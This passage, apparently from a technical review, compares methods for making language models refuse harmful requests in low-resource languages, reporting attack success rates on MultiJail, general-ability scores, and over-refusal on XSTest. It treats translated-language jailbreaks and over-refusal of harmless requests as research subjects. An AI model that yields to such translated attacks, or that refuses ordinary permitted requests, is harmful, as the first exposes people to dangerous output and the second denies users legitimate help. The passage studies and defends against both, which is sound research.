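In Llama 3.1 8B, training only selected neurons, which hold 0.51% of the parameters, lowered the attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.5% to 2.2%. Training all the parameters lowered it to 3.8%, so selecting neurons made only a small difference to safety. The difference in general ability was larger. In Gemma 2 9B, training the selected neurons changed accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 79.0% to 79.4%, while full training lowered it to 12.9%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the fully trained model must often have failed to give a usable answer. This suggests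 poorly chosen training settings more than an unavoidable effect of full training. In Qwen3-8B, full training lowered MMLU accuracy from 85.0% to 79.7%, while training the selected neurons lowered it to 84.1%. Zhang and colleagues cite example answers as evidence that the model still responds normally to harmless requests.

Miao and colleagues instead trained only the parameters in the English safety pathways, the connected feed-forward neurons described earlier. They again used translated requests and refusals.

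On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the average attack success rate on MultiJail in five languages from 34.9% to 4.6%, compared with 5.3% for Zhang and colleagues' method. The MMMLU score fell by less than half a point. In a comparison across more languages, LoRA did nearly as well on Llama (5.9% against 5.0%) and equally well on Gemma (2.5% for both), but it updates more parameters.

The large advantage over LoRA that Miao and colleagues report is on Qwen3-8B, where their method reached 8.3% on MultiJail and LoRA reached 24.9%. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because two tables that supposedly cover different sets of languages both list the 8.3%, one with a baseline of 15.2% and the other with a baseline of 28.1%.

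Miao and colleagues report 2.5% for Gemma after LoRA, which also makes it more likely that the 33.1% in Zhang and colleagues' table is a copying error.

Miao and colleagues are the only group here to report over-refusal rates, which they measured with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. After training, the refusal rate on these prompts fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B. XSTest is in English, and Miao and colleagues do not mention translating it, so these figures do not show whether the models now refuse harmless requests in Bengali or Swahili, the languages in which training changed refusals most.

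### Why shared parameters are not enough

Miao and colleagues also worked out when training the English pathways should help another language. Let g_E and g_B be the gradients of the safety loss in English and Bengali for the parameters that both languages use, and let α be the weight given to the Bengali data. For a small training step, the Bengali loss changes by approximately

ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_B · g_E + α‖g_B‖²)

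The dot product of g_E and g_B measures whether the two languages need the same change. If g_E is (2, 1) and g_B is (1, 1), the dot product is 3, so training on English alone (α = 0) lowers the Bengali loss by 3η. If g_E is (1, −2) instead, the dot product is −1, and English training raises the Bengali loss by η. Including Bengali data with α = 1 adds ‖g_B‖² = 2 to this −1, so the Bengali loss falls by η instead.

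This could explain how training on English data alone made Gemma less safe on average in Zhang and colleagues' study, if that result is real, since training can reduce safety through shared parameters as well as improve it. Miao and colleagues compared how individual neurons respond to harmful and harmless prompts in each language, rather than comparing the gradients directly. They found that the differences agreed across languages, though they suggest that Nepali may depend more on its own training data.

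In an MoE model, restricting training to English neurons or pathways would freeze any expert that Bengali uses and English does not. These are the experts that English training is most likely to have missed. Restricted training might still work if these experts can already turn a stronger harm signal into a refusal, as most of the steering results from Sarvam-30B suggest.

### Merging and editing models

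Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, combine two fine-tuned versions of a model without training the result. They fine-tune one copy on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in the target language and another on 2,000 English safety examples. For each layer, they measure how far each kind of training moved the weights relative to their original size, then divide by the total over all layers:

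p = relative change in this layer / sum of relative changes in all layers

If a layer accounts for 4% of the safety model's change and 3% of the language model's, the difference is 0.01. The merged model uses the safety model's layer if the difference is above 0.001, the language model's layer if it is below −0.001, and the average of the two if it is in between. A second version of the method makes the same choice separately for attention and feed-forward blocks.

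Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary instructions raised its share of unsafe answers on MultiJail from 46.0% to 53.9% across Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Merging lowered the share to 31.4%, but the English safety examples alone lowered it more, to 24.2%. On Qwen3-8B, the English examples barely changed the share (from 41.4% to 41.3%), while merging by layer lowered it to 38.1%.

The merge makes most sense for a developer who already has a model adapted to one language and wants to restore its safety. The language-trained models in this study are a weak example of this use, because Llama's average MGSM score fell from 51.5% to 48.8% after language training. The merged model scored 50.2%. The main experiments do not cover over-refusal.

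These safety figures come from one automatic judge. A second judge gave the same models much lower rates, 32.6% for the original Llama and 18.7% for the merge by layer. In Swahili, the two judges' rates for the original model were 41 points apart (55.9% and 14.7%). People who read the Swahili answers in Korean translation agreed with the two judges only 64% and 70% of the time, so the Swahili results are weak evidence of how safe the models are.

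Sparse weight editing, which Liang and colleagues proposed in a separate paper from the one on RASA, calculates a change to the weights directly. It selects feed-forward neurons whose activity differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. It then looks for a weight change ΔW that makes these neurons respond to harmful prompts in, say, Bengali as they do in English, by minimising

‖X_harmful ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_harmless ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

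Here X_harmful and X_harmless are the layer's inputs for the two kinds of prompt, and D is how far the neurons' values fall short of their values for English. The middle term penalises any effect on harmless prompts, and the last term keeps the change small. A constraint also limits the rank of ΔW, which is the number of independent directions in which it can act. The problem has an exact solution, so finding ΔW takes no repeated training steps.

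Suppose a neuron receives the input (1, 1) on a harmful Bengali prompt and (1, 0) on a harmless one, and its value on the harmful prompt is 2 too low. Adding (0, 2) to its weights raises that value by 2 and doesn't change its value on the harmless prompt. If both prompts gave the input (1, 1), any change to the weights would affect both equally. The method therefore works only to the extent that the model already separates harmful from harmless requests in the target language.

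Liang and colleagues tested seven dense models with 313 harmful prompts per language. The table gives the number of unsafe answers for two of the models.

| Model and language | Original | Edited | MPO | MPO and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Japanese | 39 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Japanese | 79 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
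| Llama 3.2 3B, Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |

Averaged over languages, the edit beat MPO on both Llama models but did worse than MPO on all five Qwen models. Combining the two gave the best average on every model. The edit made Hebrew results slightly worse on both Llama models, though a change from 39 to 46 could be due to chance.

General ability changed little in most models. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 31.6% on MGSM and from 49.4% to 49.2% on a multilingual version of MMLU. However, the choice of prompts used in the calculation is critical. With only one of the two sets of prompts, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on MGSM fell to 0.1%. The penalty on harmless prompts should help to prevent over-refusal, but the main results include no test of it.

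Both methods would need changes for an MoE model. Merging would copy whole layers from the English safety model, including experts that the English examples had barely changed. Sparse weight editing would have to calculate a separate change for each expert using only the tokens the router sends to it, and some experts might receive too few.

### Training the router to follow English

In *RA-MoE*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the finding that routing in the middle layers is similar across languages, and that languages whose routing differs more from English tend to perform worse. They run the model on the same problems in English and a target language, and select those it solves only in English. They then identify up to eight task experts in each middle layer, which are the experts that receive more routing weight on correctly solved English problems than on ordinary English sentences.

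The model then trains on problems and answers in the target language. For the problems it had solved only in English, the loss has an extra term:

L = L_answer + λ D_KL(r_English ‖ r_target)

Every r lists each task expert's average routing weight, followed by the combined weight of all other experts. The English values stay fixed, so training moves the target language's routing towards them.

Suppose a layer has two task experts, with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 in English and 0.1 each in Bengali. Including the remaining weight as a third entry, the lists are (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and the divergence is 0.157. About 0.105 of this comes from the task experts' combined weight, which is 0.4 in English but only 0.2 in Bengali. The other 0.052 comes from how that weight is divided between them, which is three to one in English and equally in Bengali. The penalty therefore corrects both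 the total weight on the task experts and its division among them.

Deng and colleagues tested three MoE models on school mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two of the models.

| Method | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Steering the router without training | 27.1 | 42.4 |
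| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.0 | 52.1 |
| RISE | 29.6 | 52.8 |
| RA-MoE | 31.0 | 54.6 |

The steering method here is Bandarkar and colleagues', which promotes task experts. It gained much less here than in their own tests on other models. RISE trains only the experts tied to a particular language. In Qwen1.5-MoE, RA-MoE gained 12.3 points, of which 9.8 came from ordinary fine-tuning and 2.5 from the routing term. In OLMoE, fine-tuning and the routing term each added about 2 points.

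### What RA-MoE would need to improve refusal

In safety training, the closest equivalent of a problem the model solves only in English is a harmful request it refuses only in English. Training would pair each such request with a refusal in the target language, and a routing term in the loss would pull the routing towards that of the English refusal. The routing term would help only if several conditions held.

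Promoting particular experts would work only if those experts matter for refusal, not just for the topic. Comparing refused requests about explosives with ordinary English sentences would mostly select experts for chemistry and crime. Comparing the refused requests with harmless ones on the same subjects would be better, though routing appears to depend more on subject than on whether the model refuses.

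For the penalty to help, routing in the middle layers would also have to be part of the problem. In Sarvam-30B, the experts most associated with harm in those layers are already largely the same across languages, so the penalty might have little to correct. They differ in the layers near the output, where RA-MoE doesn't apply the penalty. Extending it to those layers would be risky, because Qwen3-30B-A3B depends on language-specific experts in its late layers to answer in the right language.

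Finally, the promoted experts would have to be able to produce refusals. In the RASA experiments, training only the router to send jailbreaks to the experts used for refused requests produced few refusals. RA-MoE also trains on the answers, so it would not depend on routing alone. Any test should therefore compare it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same refusals and include harmless requests that the model answers correctly in English, to check whether the training only teaches the model to refuse more.

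RISE suggests a more direct test of whether English training misses some experts, which is to train only a language's own experts on refusals. If that closes most of the safety gap, those experts were probably part of the cause.

### How the methods compare

The table gives one result for each method. Each figure shows how much a method changed a particular model. The tests used different languages, judges and starting models, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. Attack success rates are in percent, and the figure for layer swapping is the share of unsafe answers.

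| Method | Data in the target language | Attack success | General ability | Harmless requests refused | MoE model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | Requests with safe and harmful answers | LLaMA-3-8B: 21.2 → 11.8 | MMMLU 48.2 → 47.9 | No figure in these comparisons | No |
| Self-distillation | Requests only | LLaMA-3-8B: 21.2 → 2.0 | MMMLU 48.2 → 48.2 | Not in main results | No |
| English safety neurons | Requests with refusals | Llama 3.1 8B: 31.5 → 2.2 | Gemma 2 9B, MMLU 79.0 → 79.4 | Examples only | No |
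| Safety pathways | Requests with refusals | Llama 3.1 8B: 34.9 → 4.6 | MGSM 40.7 → 40.9 | Llama 6.4 → 4.0, Qwen3-8B 1.6 → 5.6 | No |
| Layer swapping | 70,000–80,000 ordinary instructions | Llama 3.1 8B: 46.0 → 31.4 | MGSM 51.5 → 50.2 | Not in main results | No |
| Sparse weight editing | Harmful and harmless prompts | Qwen2.5-7B: 12.5 → 5.7 | MGSM 32.0 → 31.6 | Not in main results | No |
| RA-MoE | Task problems with answers | Not tested | Qwen1.5-MoE, trained tasks: 42.3 → 54.6 | Not tested | Yes |

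Self-distillation looks like the best method for a developer with an MoE model to test first. It had the strongest results on languages outside its training data, needs no answers, and can update any expert that the target language uses. It is unknown whether it would keep this advantage on an MoE model.

### Whose definition of harm

Most of these methods use English as the standard for what a model should refuse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method risks imposing English-language safety norms on other cultures, because it anchors every language to neurons selected in English. Translated training data have a similar effect, because each translated request keeps the label it had in English.

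A model might then refuse requests that most speakers of a language consider acceptable, for example about medicine, religion or politics. It might also answer requests that only someone with local knowledge would recognize as harmful, such as those that use a slur or name an extremist group. Attack success rates on translated benchmarks would not reveal either error, because the benchmarks carry the same English labels.

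The objection is weaker for requests that are dangerous everywhere, such as instructions for building a bomb. For these, an English anchor protects people whose languages currently get little protection, and waiting for locally written data in every language would leave them exposed. For other requests, developers can add examples written by local speakers and have those speakers review what the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues also call for cultural verification and rigorous testing.

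Local data is easier to add with some methods than with others. Training on selected neurons or pathways can use any request paired with a suitable answer, so local examples can be added to the translated ones. Self-distillation is less flexible because the teacher has to detect the harm. If the model hasn't learned that a Javanese word is a slur, the teacher will answer the request and the student will learn to do the same. Sparse weight editing needs an English counterpart for each harmful prompt to set its target, and a local slur may not have one.

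Self-distillation doesn't depend on using English as the anchor. When Qin and colleagues used Chinese requests and Chinese reasoning for the teacher with Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate on MultiJail was 11.8%, slightly higher than the 10.0% with English. But with a Chinese anchor, Javanese speakers would still get refusals based on the model's judgements in another language.

Local review is difficult because native speakers willing to check harmful material are hard to recruit, as Neuwinger and colleagues found, and speakers of the same language may disagree. For instance, Arabic speakers in different countries live under different laws on speech and religion. A practical compromise would be to use the English anchor for widely agreed harms and have local reviewers focus on requests where a translated label is most likely to be wrong.
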